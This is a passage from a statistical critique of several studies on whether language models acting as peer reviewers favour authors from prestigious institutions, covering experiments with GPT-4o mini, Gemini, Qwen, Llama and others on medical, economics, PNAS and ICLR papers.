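| Qwen 2.5 | 57 | 71 | 61 | 0.054 |

No model's result was significant at the usual 5% level, and Shen and colleagues conclude that none showed affiliation bias. Yet their abstract also calls Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 "substantially biased". The earlier preprint, *Comparative Study of Open-Source Large Language Models for Peer Review* (2025), said more accurately that the two models' results approached significance.

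### What lay behind the two near misses

Neither of the low *p*-values is good evidence of a preference for prestige. The team used a chi-square test, which adds up how far each count is from the number expected if affiliation made no difference. For Gemma 2, nearly all of the total comes from the bottom quartile, where the model put 19 papers without an affiliation, 7 with NIH and 8 with Walter Reed. The model was harsher when no institution was listed, but it treated the two institutions almost identically.

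For Qwen 2.5, about 70% of the total comes from the 11 of 600 judgements that put a paper in the top or bottom quartile, and the test is unreliable with such small numbers. These judgements also don't fit a simple preference for prestige, because Qwen 2.5 put six papers in the top quartile when it saw no affiliation but only two when it saw NIH. If we count only whether a paper landed in the top or bottom half, the *p*-value rises from 0.054 to about 0.30.

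All five models put more papers in the top half under NIH than under Walter Reed. The combined counts are 536 and 515 out of 1,000, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. If the direction were random and independent for each model, all five would agree about one time in 16, but the models read the same papers, so they were not fully independent. The average quartile also favours NIH in only four of the five models. An unpaired calculation gives the gap a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the data are consistent with either no bias or a small one.

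Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and DeepSeek's model put most papers in the third quartile whatever the affiliation, and slightly fewer when the affiliation is NIH than when it is Walter Reed. These counts don't support the suggestion in the paper's discussion section that the three models demote papers from elite institutions to that quartile.

### How much the null result rules out

With 200 papers in each version, the experiment was likely to detect only a large gap. Qwen 2.5 put about a third of its papers in the top half. At that rate, a simple comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 13 points, which is larger than the 12.5 points attributed to human reviewers. Qwen 2.5's gap between NIH and Walter Reed was 5 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 14.

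The choice of institutions also made a gap less likely. The team took the first and last institutions in a ranking by citations over six years. The last, Walter Reed, is a well-known US Army medical research centre, and its name probably appears in many of the medical papers used to train language models. It therefore contrasts less with the top institution than an obscure college would. With only one institution at each level, the result might also depend on the models' associations with these two names, such as military medicine, rather than on prestige in general.

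Guessing a journal's quartile also differs from judging quality. Shen and colleagues cite research that found a correlation of only about 0.4 between the quality of medical articles and the impact of their journals. If researchers at leading institutions publish more often in leading journals, affiliation is fair evidence of where a paper appeared, so a model that guessed higher quartiles for NIH papers could have been doing the task as asked. A reviewer who favored NIH papers when judging quality would be showing affiliation bias as the human experiments measure it.

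The models were bad at the task. The best exact accuracy was 35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team also counted a guess as loosely correct if it was within one quartile of the truth. The models scored between 76% and 84% on this measure, but answering "second quartile" every time would score 75%.

Under statistical discrimination, readers this inaccurate should rely heavily on reputation. These models apparently did not, or did so too little to affect the quartile results. Quartiles can hide a small shift, because it changes the answer only for papers already near a boundary. Llama 3.3 placed more than 90% of papers in the top half without any affiliation, so adding one could not raise that share much.

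The preprint suggested that language models might make peer review fairer, but the published paper says that any gain in fairness does not make up for the models' poor accuracy.

### Why a paired test can find what an unpaired test misses

Each model read 200 papers three times each, but the chi-square test treats the 600 judgements as if they came from 600 different papers. Papers differ a great deal from one another, and the test counts those differences as noise. A paired test compares two versions of the same paper, so differences in strength between papers don't affect the comparison.

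The table below shows a hypothetical split of the papers. The totals come from Qwen 2.5, which put 71 papers in the top half with an NIH affiliation and 61 with a Walter Reed affiliation, but the four numbers inside the table are invented.

| | Top half under Walter Reed | Bottom half under Walter Reed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half under NIH | 57 | 14 | 71 |
| Bottom half under NIH | 4 | 125 | 129 |
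| Total | 61 | 139 | 200 |

An unpaired test compares only the totals, 71 out of 200 and 61 out of 200, and gives a *p*-value of about 0.29, so the gap looks like chance.

McNemar's test, the usual paired test for yes-or-no answers, ignores the 182 papers that landed in the same half both times, because they don't show which affiliation helped. Of the 18 papers that moved, 14 did better under NIH and 4 under Walter Reed. If affiliation had no effect, each of these 18 would be equally likely to move either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. The same 400 judgements therefore give a *p*-value of 0.03 instead of 0.29.

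Pairing helps only if the model is fairly consistent about each paper. If its two judgements of each paper were independent, with the same totals, we would expect about 49 papers to do better under NIH and 39 to do better under Walter Reed. The difference would still be 10 papers, but that is small compared with the 88 papers whose judgement changed, and the paired test would also give a p-value of about 0.29.

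We would need the paper-by-paper answers, not just the published totals, to tell which case is closer to the truth. Shen and colleagues offer their data on request. Because the models had a medium randomness setting, some papers would change quartile even with the same affiliation. Running the same version of each paper twice would show how many.

A much smaller project with real data suggests how much pairing could matter. In *Bias in Large Language Models (LLMs) for Kidney Transplant Publications*, Kligys, Kuppachi and colleagues asked three models to accept or reject 40 abstracts with and without affiliations. The affiliations in this student project, which also involved Shen and Wang, were apparently the papers' real ones, not swapped ones. The students rated Mistral and Llama 3 as the least biased. But without affiliations Mistral had accepted every abstract and Llama 3 all but one,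 so adding a famous affiliation could hardly increase their acceptances.

GPT-3.5 was stricter, and its verdicts changed when it saw affiliations. It accepted 18 of the 19 papers from prestigious institutions, up from 13, and 16 of the 21 others, down from 17. Kligys and colleagues report a statistical difference between the two groups once the affiliations were visible, but an unpaired test of the counts with affiliations shown gives a *p*-value of about 0.19. That test does not account for the prestigious group's lower acceptance rate before affiliations were shown.

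If those six verdicts were the only ones that changed, a test based on each paper's own change would give a *p*-value of about 0.01. If other verdicts also changed, in both directions, the result would be weaker. Forty abstracts are too few to explain why the same family of model moved by 26 points for prestigious papers in this project, while von Wedel and colleagues found a gap of only 1.7 points.

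## Two large tests of GPT-4o mini as editor and referee

Two experiments from 2025 tested a single model, GPT-4o mini, on far more papers and bylines than earlier tests had used. It is a small, cheap OpenAI model, now well behind the best. Both teams gave it the text of real papers under many bylines and found that it preferred famous universities, but their headline results look quite different. Because the model was the same, the difference probably comes from the papers, the bylines and the questions.

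### Thirty economics papers under 301 bylines

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025) started with 30 papers. Nine came from three of the five leading economics journals, nine from respected mid-tier journals, and nine from journals unranked by RePEc, a database that ranks economics journals and authors. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other three after being told to produce papers fit for a top-five journal.

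Each paper appeared under 30 names: ten of RePEc's highest-ranked economists, ten from near the bottom of its top quarter, and ten random names, with equal numbers of men and women. The team made 300 bylines by pairing every name with each of nine universities and with no university, then added one version with neither name nor university. Thirty papers in 301 versions each give 9,030 submissions. The model answered ten questions about each submission three times, and the team averaged the three answers to each question.

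This design includes an unknown author at a famous institution, a byline missing from the experiments of Okike and Huber. Each university appears equally often with each name, so the effect of the institution is separate from that of author prominence. But the published analysis estimates only an average effect for each university and for each group of names, so it doesn't show whether a famous university helps an unknown author more than it helps a prominent one.

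The table shows the effects on two scores, each from 0 to 10. The desk-review score measures whether a top-five journal should send the paper to referees, and the acceptance score measures whether the journal should publish it.

| Change in the byline | Desk-review score | Acceptance score |
|---|---|---|
| No university → MIT | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| No university → Harvard | +0.21 | +0.19 |
| No university → London School of Economics (LSE) | +0.18 | +0.15 |
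| No university → Warwick | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| No university → Nanyang Technological University (NTU), Singapore | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| No university → Tokyo | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| No university → Cape Town | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No university → Chulalongkorn, Thailand | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| No university → Malaya, Malaysia | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Lower-ranked economist → top economist | +0.38 | +0.30 |

The university effects have a margin of error of about 0.04 points because they come from comparing versions of the same paper. An LSE affiliation raised the score more than three times as much as a Warwick one, and both universities are in England, so the model was not simply rewarding rich countries. A top economist's name raised the score more than any university did, as statistical discrimination would predict.

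Harvard's advantage of 0.207 points is about 3% of the average desk-review score. To show that such small advantages could matter, the team imagines top-five journals with 140 slots for 2,000 submissions. It estimates that advantages of 2% each for gender, university and fame would raise the number of slots going to prominent men at top institutions from 23 to 30. But compounding three advantages of 2% gives only about 25. Reaching 30 requires a gain of 2 percentage points on an acceptance rate of 7%, a relative increase of 29%.

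The model also chose a recommendation from a six-step scale. A Harvard, MIT or LSE affiliation raised the chance of acceptance, either outright or after very minor revisions, by about 2 percentage points on average. None of the low-ranked papers got such a recommendation, so they contributed nothing to this gain. For a top-five paper by a lower-ranked male economist, by contrast, the published coefficients imply that a Harvard affiliation raises the chance from about 23% to 29%.

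Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that a top economist's name adds about 1.5 points, but their coefficients imply roughly 10. The smaller figure is probably a mistake. If so, the author's prominence affected recommendations more than the institution did, by an even wider margin than for scores.

### Why MIT could make up for a lower-ranked journal

The study's most striking claim is that a mid-tier paper with an MIT author gets the same predicted acceptance score as a top-five paper with an NTU author. The arithmetic is right, since the estimates for a lower-ranked male economist are 8.52 for the mid-tier paper from MIT and 8.55 for the top-five paper from NTU.

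But an MIT affiliation had only a small gap to close, because the model barely distinguished between papers from the two groups of journals. With no university shown, the top-five papers led by only 0.27 points on acceptance. On desk review, their average lead was about 0.16, less than the 0.29 points that an MIT affiliation added.

Both groups scored more than three points above the low-ranked papers, but that distinction was easy because the low-ranked set included a paper about teaching spreadsheets to fashion-management students and another about combat stress. The model did badly on harder comparisons. It gave the AI-written papers a higher average desk-review score than the genuine top-five papers, and it predicted more citations for the mid-tier papers than for the top-five papers.

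The same model separated the tiers much better when it had to choose a recommendation. It gave favourable verdicts to about 30% of top-five submissions and 8% of mid-tier ones. The equivalence disappears on this measure, where the coefficients imply about a 7% chance of a favourable verdict for the mid-tier paper from MIT and 22% for the top-five paper from NTU. So the claim reflects a real bias, but it also reflects the use of a question on which the model gave nearly every respectable paper about 8.5.

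### A hint about famous authors

Pataranutaporn and colleagues repeated the recommendation question with a longer prompt that described what top-five journals publish. The prompt included a statement that papers by well-known authors or from prestigious institutions are "more likely to receive attention and scrutiny during the review process". The team interprets this as an implicit instruction not to favour such papers without evaluating them thoroughly.

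The longer prompt made the model much stricter. The share of favourable verdicts on top-five papers fell from 30% to about 12%. Harvard and MIT still had an advantage of about 2 percentage points, which was now larger relative to the lower rate. Harvard's odds ratio for a better recommendation rose from 1.38 to 1.97, although that increase could be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that instructions cannot remove the bias. The line about scrutiny was one item in a long list of features that distinguish top-five papers, under a heading about network effects and prestige. It could just as well be read to mean that famous names are a sign of top-five quality. Other teams have since given models much plainer instructions.

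### Ten papers and 402,500 outputs

*Prestige over merit*, by Anthony Howell of Arizona State University and colleagues, describes a more elaborate simulation. The team took ten recent papers from *PNAS* (four in the physical sciences, three in biology and three in the social sciences) and paired each with 40 invented names and four American universities, two elite and two less prestigious ones nearby. Because the names were invented, author prominence played no part.

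The model ran every combination 50 times for each of five prompts. As editor, it scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to desk-reject it, that is, to turn it down without sending it to reviewers. As reviewer, it first received abstracts of recent *PNAS* papers in the field. It then scored the paper, wrote comments and said whether to reject it. The bylines account for 400,000 outputs, and 500 blind runs of each prompt bring the total to 402,500. (The 2025 version counted the blind runs only once and gave 400,500.)

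| | No author shown | Elite university | Less prestigious university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's score | 81.4 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Desk rejections | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Reviewer's score | 71.8 | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | 8.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% |

The 2025 version reported that revealing the authors' identities cut reviewer rejections by about 25%, from 6.7% to 5.0%. This compares papers with any byline to papers with none. The effect of prestige is the difference between the two kinds of university, which is 0.5 percentage points. The table doesn't support the claim by Howell's team that prestige is the main channel through which identity affects rejection. Papers from the less prestigious universities were also rejected less often than anonymous ones, so most of the drop doesn't depend on which university the model saw.

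The 25% figure also uses the wrong baseline. It divides by 6.7%, the average rejection rate over all outputs, nearly all of which had a byline, when the blind rate was 8.2%. The estimated drop of 1.7 points compares the blind version with one by a white man at an elite university, not with the average version with a byline. On average, showing a byline reduced rejections from 8.2% to 6.7%, or by 18%. Even that drop could be chance (*p* = 0.22), since the 95% interval runs from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of about 1.

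The original analysis made the results look far more certain than they were. It adjusted for similarities between outputs that shared a name or an institution, but this adjustment is unreliable with only four institutions. It gave the prestige gap in rejections a standard error of 0.01 points. Treating every output as independent gives 0.18, and even that is probably too small. The 2026 revision groups the outputs by name only and corrects for the number of tests.

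### Where the rejections came from

The revised tables show that the model desk-rejected only biology papers, never physical or social science papers, and that its overall desk-rejection rate stayed at 10.0% regardless of the byline. Most likely, the model rejected one of the three biology papers almost every time and the other nine papers almost never. In 2025 the team had reported a significant rise in desk rejections for less prestigious universities, from 10.00% to 10.02%, a difference of about eight decisions out of 40,000.

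Reviewer rejections were nearly as concentrated. In the physical and social sciences, the estimated prestige gap was zero to within about a tenth of a point, which suggests the model hardly ever rejected those papers. In biology the gap was 1.6 points, with an interval from about 0 to 3.3 (*p* = 0.06), and it was far from significant after correction for the 65 tests by field.

Howell's team suggested that prestige matters more in biology because the work depends on well-equipped laboratories, which makes affiliation a better guide to whether the work can be trusted. Heesen's argument about taking results on trust supports the same explanation. But the other fields had so few rejections that the editor's scores are a better test. In those scores, the penalty for a less prestigious university was largest in the social sciences (1.7%), followed by biology (1.1%) and the physical sciences (0.5%).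 All three results remain significant after the correction, and their order does not fit the laboratory explanation.

One finding about rejections does survive correction. The effect of a less prestigious university on the rejection rate was 1.6 points higher for women than for men. Since the overall gap was 0.5 points, a less prestigious university raised women's rejection rate by about 1.3 points and slightly lowered men's. But nearly all the rejections came from three papers, so the pattern could easily be peculiar to them.

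The two experiments found fairly similar effects on scores. In the *PNAS* simulation, elite universities added about 0.08 standard deviations to the editor's score and 0.05 to the reviewer's. In economics, Harvard added 0.10 to the desk-review score and MIT added 0.14. The economics papers varied much more in quality, which increases the standard deviation and makes its score gaps look smaller. The headline results differ largely because they use yes-or-no decisions, which change only for papers close to the threshold, and compare named papers with blind ones.

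### Recognising the real authors

Before the main experiment, Howell's team found that GPT-4o mini could identify from the text alone who had really written six of the ten *PNAS* papers. It had no internet access, and the papers had appeared in early 2025, too late for its training data. The team concluded that the titles and authors' names must have been in the training data anyway, especially for papers with earlier media coverage. Preprints could also have put them there.

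The team changed the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer name the authors. Without this step, the model might have associated a "blind" paper with its real authors, and an invented byline would have conflicted with what it had learned. Either would probably have led the team to underestimate the effect of a byline. The fix may be incomplete, because a model that cannot name a paper's authors may still respond to familiar text.

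Pataranutaporn and colleagues report no such check. They relied on publication dates, choosing papers from 2024 and 2025, though three of these had been online since 2022. They note that economists often post working papers long before a journal publishes them. Some of the high scores for top-five papers may therefore reflect the model's memorization of the papers rather than an assessment of their text. This is a bigger problem for the claim that the model can judge quality than for the university effects, which come from comparing versions of the same text.

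### Invented CVs as a probe

Howell's team asked a model to invent careers for people at different universities, to see what assumptions about them appeared in its output. It wrote five CVs for each of the 1,600 combinations of name, university and field, 8,000 in all. For each CV, the model first made up a doctorate, a rank, a tenure status (whether the person has a permanent post) and a number of publications, then citation figures, and finally the individual publications, which totalled more than 216,000 across all the CVs.

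The invented academics at elite universities had an average of 39 publications, compared with 15 for those at less prestigious ones. The elite group's papers received more citations in the first year (15.0 against 6.3) and appeared in journals with higher impact factors (4.2 against 2.7). The results also imply that very roughly half of the elite group had tenure, compared with a few percent of the others. According to the American statistics that the team cites, tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions.

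The CVs show a strong stereotype, but they are poor evidence for why GPT-4o mini preferred elite universities. A different model, GPT-4.1 nano, wrote them. Its prompt also stated how prestigious each university was and requested a CV consistent with that level, so it did not have to infer prestige from the name. The measures are also not independent, because the model used the rank, tenure status and publication count from the first step to generate the citations.

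Even if GPT-4o mini makes the same assumptions, they had little influence on its reviews. An imagined author with more than twice the publications gained less than one point out of 100. Under statistical discrimination, this would mean the model gave most of the weight to the text. A better probe would use the same model, leave out the prestige label and include many more universities. This would show whether the universities whose imagined authors have the most impressive careers also get the largest bonus in reviews.

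### Small blind baselines

In both experiments, the model rated papers lowest when no author was shown. In economics, a blind paper scored 0.73 points lower on desk review than the same paper by a lower-ranked male economist with no university shown. That gap is about twice the effect of a top economist's name. Huber's human reviewers instead rated the blind version between the two named ones.

A model may treat a paper with no author as unfinished. The prompts in the *PNAS* simulation also had a field for whether the submission was blinded, which may have drawn attention to the missing name. If a missing name does lower scores, a comparison with a blind baseline cannot separate a bonus for prestige from a penalty for obscurity, because almost any byline would look like a bonus.

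The baselines are too small to tell. The economics experiment had 30 blind submissions, one per paper, and 900 for each university. The standard error of the blind effect implies that the effect varied by about a point from paper to paper, more than twice the usual variation between versions of a paper. A few papers may have lost several points while the rest hardly changed.

The 500 blind outputs per prompt in the *PNAS* simulation are also less informative than they sound, because they are 50 repetitions for each of ten papers. A rejection rate of 8.2% is 41 rejections, and if these came from biology, as most of the other rejections did, they came from only 150 outputs on three papers.

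### Why repetition cannot replace papers

Extra runs on the same papers have the same limit as extra reviewers for Huber's single manuscript. Let *a* be the standard deviation of the true gap from paper to paper, and *b* the random variation in the difference between two outputs, one for each kind of university. With *P* papers and *R* such pairs per paper, the standard error of the average gap is

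√(*a*² / *P* + *b*² / (*P* × *R*)).

More repetitions reduce only the second term. At the rejection rates in the *PNAS* simulation, *b* is about 35 percentage points. If *a* is 1 point, then ten papers with 4,000 pairs each give a standard error of 0.36 points. Unlimited repetitions on those ten papers would lower it only to 0.32, but spreading the same 40,000 pairs over 1,000 papers would lower it to 0.18.

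This matters for the gap of 0.5 points in reviewer rejections. The published *p*-value of 0.003 treats all 80,000 named outputs as independent. If each paper counts once instead, and the gap was 1.6 points for all three biology papers and zero for the other seven, a standard *t*-test on the ten gaps gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. If a single biology paper produced the whole effect, the *p*-value would be about 0.34. The statistical adjustment for differences in manuscript quality doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't allow for some papers being more sensitive to the byline than others.

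The economics experiment has three times as many papers, and its results are more consistent. A Harvard affiliation raised the acceptance score by 0.31 points for low-ranked papers, 0.17 for mid-tier papers and 0.10 for top-five papers, all statistically significant. But the significance calculations also treat different versions of one paper as separate evidence, so they overstate how confident we can be that the results extend to other papers.

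A later revision of *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) used more papers instead of repeated ratings. It tested bias on 330 papers from 110 journals, with 27 versions of each, including a blind one, which raised the baseline from 30 submissions to 330. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 rated each version once on the six-step recommendation scale.

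The introduction reports that all four models favoured prominent institutions, whereas the abstract lists only GPT, Gemma and Llama. Llama's ratings left little room for a preference to appear, since they averaged 5.72 out of 6 in the main test of paper quality. The larger experiment gave each version either a name or a university, never both, so unlike the original design it cannot show how much a famous university helps an author unknown to the model.

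## Nine language models reviewing machine-learning papers

GPT-4o mini was also one of nine models that *Justice in Judgment* tested on 252 real submissions to ICLR 2025. All nine gave higher ratings more often when the author came from a highly ranked institution. Sai Suresh Macharla Vasu, Ivaxi Sheth and their colleagues, most of them at the CISPA research centre in Germany, also concluded that training may hide a much stronger bias in the models. The finding about ratings is solid, but the conclusion about hidden bias rests on a measure that counts a difference of a hundredth of a point as a win.

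The team took 12 papers from each of 21 subfields, six that ICLR had accepted and six it had rejected. It chose eight higher-ranked institutions, such as MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua, and eight lower-ranked ones, such as Savannah State University in the United States and the University of Lagos in Nigeria. For each institution, it invented one male and one female author with names common in the institution's country. This made 32 versions of every paper, so each model wrote 8,064 reviews.

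The prompt contained the full paper and an instruction to be "extremely selective and critical". The model wrote comments on strengths and weaknesses, then gave an overall rating from 1 to 10. For each paper, the team compared each of the 16 higher-ranked versions with each of the 16 lower-ranked ones and counted wins, losses and ties across the 256 comparisons.

Seven of the models were open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the other two were GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. All nine are far behind today's best models. According to the study, all nine came out before ICLR's submission deadline in autumn 2024, but DeepSeek released its R1 models in January 2025. Some models may therefore have been trained on some of these papers, though that would affect all 32 versions of a paper alike.

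### Hard and soft ratings

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. When it reaches the overall rating, it might give a 6 a probability of 70% and a 7 a probability of 20%. The hard rating is the single score that the model writes down when it always picks the most likely token, in this case 6. The soft rating is the average of all ten possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

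soft rating = 1 × *P*(1) + 2 × *P*(2) + … + 10 × *P*(10)

Suppose a model reviews one paper under two universities and gives these probabilities, with zero for all other scores.

| | *P*(5) | *P*(6) | *P*(7) | Hard rating | Soft rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked university | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 6 | 6.1 |
| Lower-ranked university | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 6 | 6.0 |

The hard ratings are tied, but the higher-ranked university wins on the soft ratings. The team rounded soft ratings to two decimals, so 6.01 against 6.00 would also have counted as a win.

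Soft ratings are a sensible tool. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove that a model can assess two texts differently and still give them the same whole-number score, and that the weighted average can distinguish them. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, report that soft scores usually work better than hard ones when models act as judges. But in this experiment the model writes its comments first and the rating probabilities depend on them, so the soft rating is not a separate assessment made before the review. If a different name on the first page changes a sentence in the comments, the soft rating will usually change a little too.

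### Results across the nine models

The table combines accepted and rejected papers and shows the percentage of all comparisons in which each group of institutions got the higher rating. The remaining comparisons were ties. The team reports no soft ratings for Gemini or GPT-4o mini. The last column is a rough estimate, explained below.

| Model | Hard: higher-ranked wins | Hard: lower-ranked wins | Soft: higher-ranked wins | Soft: lower-ranked wins | Estimated gap in points |
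|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.1% | 7.5% | – | – | 0.19 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.3% | 9.7% | 51% | 30% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 6.6% | – | – | 0.09 |
| Mistral Small | 14.2% | 4.9% | 66% | 29% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | 14.0% | 9.9% | 54% | 44% | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek R1 (Llama 8B) | 13.8% | 10.1% | 53% | 44% | 0.04 |
| Ministral 8B | 5.1% | 1.7% | 68% | 28% | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.9% | 1.0% | 59% | 27% | 0.02 |
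| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 2.4% | 53% | 35% | 0.01 |

Most comparisons of hard ratings are ties, ranging from about two thirds for Gemini to 96% for Llama 3.1 70B. When the ratings differ, every model more often gives the higher rating to the higher-ranked institution, for both accepted and rejected papers.

Many of the rating differences have nothing to do with prestige. Gemini rated 68 papers differently depending on whether they were attributed to MIT or Cambridge, two of the best universities in the world, with MIT ahead on 36 and Cambridge on 32. Between MIT and Midlands State University in Zimbabwe, its rating differed on 94 papers, and MIT was ahead on 83 of them. The evidence of bias is that MIT's lead was 83 to 11 over Midlands State but only 36 to 32 over Cambridge.

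### From win rates to points

*Justice in Judgment* does not give an average difference in points in its main text or appendices, but we can estimate it from the hard ratings. If unequal ratings always differ by exactly one point, the average gap is the share of wins minus the share of losses. For Gemini that is 26.1% − 7.5%, or 0.19 points on the ten-point scale.

The assumption looks reasonable. The paper quotes 23 pairs of reviews in which the higher-ranked institution did better. The ratings differ by one point in 21 of those pairs and by two in the rest. Larger differences would raise the estimates somewhat, but the gap is probably still under a tenth of a point for seven of the nine models.

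### Does training hide a bias?

Ministral 8B is the team's main example of hidden bias. On accepted papers, the higher-ranked institution won 4.3% of comparisons by hard rating but 68.6% by soft rating. The team suggests that instruction tuning and similar training, which companies use partly to reduce social bias, have made the model look neutral while its internal scoring "remains heavily skewed".

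But the lower-ranked institutions' share also rose, from 1.5% to 26.6%. Excluding ties, the higher-ranked institution won 74% of comparisons by hard rating and 72% by soft rating, so soft ratings break the ties in roughly the same proportions as the hard ratings. The same holds for the other models. Across all papers, none of the seven models with soft ratings favors higher-ranked institutions more strongly in untied comparisons by soft rating than by hard rating, and for QwQ the higher-ranked institution's share drops from 70% to 63%.

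A small gap is enough to produce Ministral's figures. If the difference in soft rating between two versions of a paper followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.04 points and a standard deviation of 0.07, the higher-ranked institution would win about 69% of comparisons, lose about 26% and tie in about 5%. The actual figures were 68.6%, 26.6% and 4.8%. If soft ratings are spread evenly between whole numbers, rounding would turn a shift of 0.04 points into a lead of about four percentage points in hard ratings. The actual lead was 2.8 percentage points. Both measures are therefore consistent with one small bias, without supposing that training has hidden a large one.

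Whole-number scores also hide preferences that nobody has tried to train away. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked models to score pairs of chatbot answers, one of which people had marked as better. Llama 3.1 8B, which is also among the nine models here, gave both answers the same hard score in 35% of pairs. In those tied pairs, the better answer had the higher soft score 69% of the time. The model had a slight preference for better answers that didn't show in the hard score, and there is little reason to think training had suppressed it.

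The gender comparisons in *Justice in Judgment* show the same jump, even though there is hardly any bias in them. When Llama 3.1 70B reviewed accepted papers from MIT, male names won 1.6% of comparisons by hard rating and female names won 1.8%. By soft rating, the figures were 35.5% and 40.1%. Both rates rose because soft ratings produced fewer ties.

These results don't rule out an effect of training on affiliation bias, because all nine models had already been through that training and the experiment didn't include earlier versions for comparison. An experimenter could test for an effect by running the same papers through a model before and after the training. If training masks a bias, the gap in hard ratings should shrink while the gap in soft ratings, measured in points, stays about the same.

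### Reviews that mention the university

Some of the bias is explicit. Gemini wrote that a Lagos affiliation "raises a flag for potential resource constraints" and rated the paper 6, but it rated the same paper 8 when the affiliation was Peking University. It raised similar doubts about Midlands State and Savannah State, but never mentioned a higher-ranked institution in any review. QwQ 32B, which writes out its reasoning, in many cases mentioned higher-ranked institutions favorably. It called a Carnegie Mellon affiliation "a good sign" and gave the author's MIT affiliation as one reason for its high confidence in another review.

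An author's limited resources are a poor reason to mark down these papers. An author with little computing power may be unable to run a large experiment, but the manuscript already reported the experiments. A doubt about whether the author had run them would be more relevant, and would fit Heesen's point about taking results on trust. Gemini came close to raising that doubt when it wrote that a Midlands State affiliation might raise questions about reproducibility.

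The remarks do not reliably predict the rating. Two of QwQ's reviews contain the same remark, that Savannah State "might not be a top institution, but that shouldn't affect the review". Both papers got a 7, which was a point lower than the first received under Tsinghua and a point higher than the second received under ETH Zurich. In another review, QwQ wrote that a paper attributed to Savannah State might be the authors' first submission to a top venue and gave it an 8, compared with a 7 under MIT. The team calls such cases overcompensation.

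The paper does not report how many reviews mention the institution, so these examples show only that some do. A model's explanation may also be incomplete. For example, QwQ could have raised a score because of the institution's name but cited only the experiments as the reason.

### Decisions near the acceptance threshold

A difference of a tenth of a point can still change the decision on a paper near the acceptance threshold. To measure how often this happens, the team had four models rate the papers with no author shown and used those ratings to set a threshold. It then counted how many papers crossed the threshold in each direction when an author and institution were shown. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 126, so the table gives the counts.

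| Model | Higher-ranked: newly accepted | Higher-ranked: newly rejected | Lower-ranked: newly accepted | Lower-ranked: newly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (Llama 8B) | 9 | 24 | 6 | 29 |
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | 8 | 22 | 4 | 30 |
| QwQ 32B | 27 | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 21 | 13 | 13 | 22 |

The effect of showing an author differs from model to model. QwQ accepted more papers, with a net gain of 23 for higher-ranked institutions and 12 for lower-ranked ones. Both DeepSeek models became harsher towards both groups. Only Gemini became more generous to one group and harsher to the other. Comparing results only with the blind baseline would therefore suggest that QwQ favours lower-ranked institutions and that the DeepSeek models penalise higher-ranked ones.

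Higher-ranked institutions received 8 more acceptances than lower-ranked ones under the first DeepSeek model, 12 more under the second, 11 more under QwQ and 17 more under Gemini.

These figures probably overstate the effect for a typical model in the study, because the four models are the ones with the fewest ties. The paper's acceptance threshold is also unclear. ICLR accepted 31.7% of its submissions that year, and the team describes its threshold as the 31.7th percentile of a model's ratings. Taken literally, this means about two thirds of the papers would be accepted instead of one third. The paper also doesn't explain how it combined the 16 versions in each group into a single decision. Using only one version would produce more random changes than averaging all 16.

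### Ties and shared papers in the significance tests

The team tested whether each model favoured higher-ranked institutions more often than chance. All nine results are significant and would remain so after correcting for nine tests. The win rates reported for these tests are much higher than those in the main results, at 87.9% for Ministral, 90.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and 92.9% for Gemini.

These rates are higher because the test leaves out ties. Judging from the published confidence intervals, Ministral's rate comes from 58 untied cases, Gemini's from 226, and Llama 3.1 70B's from only 21. Llama favoured the higher-ranked institution in 19 of those 21 cases, which is 90.5% of them but only about 8% of all 252 papers. The paper nevertheless describes the rates as percentages of papers. Dropping ties is a legitimate way to test the direction of a bias, as in McNemar's test, but readers who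 take the result for a share of all papers will think the bias is far more common than it is.

The 64,512 comparisons for each model are far from independent, because they come from only 8,064 reviews and each rating enters 16 comparisons. One unusually harsh review of the Lagos version of a paper can therefore produce 16 wins for the other side. The team seems to have limited this problem by counting each paper at most once, since none of the implied counts exceeds 252.

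The *p*-values describe how well the result should carry over to other papers, not to other institutions. The team reports that every higher-ranked institution had a better record than every lower-ranked one in all nine models, and takes this as support for its grouping. This is weaker support than it appears, because each institution was compared only with those in the opposite group. Two equally regarded universities placed in different groups would get different records, since one would be compared with lower-ranked institutions and the other with higher-ranked ones.

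The gap also appears in most subfields, but the figures for single fields are too uncertain to rank. They are identical to those in an earlier version of *Justice in Judgment* that used half as many papers, so each is probably based on six papers. The gap in learning theory was 7.8 percentage points, close to the average of about 7, although it should be smaller than in experimental fields if readers rely less on reputation when the whole argument is on the page.

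### Prestige or country

The higher-ranked institutions are in the United States, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and China. Four of the lower-ranked ones are in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Nigeria, and the other four are in the United States, Germany and China. So half of the lower-ranked group differs from the higher-ranked group in country as well as prestige, and the authors' names change with the country.

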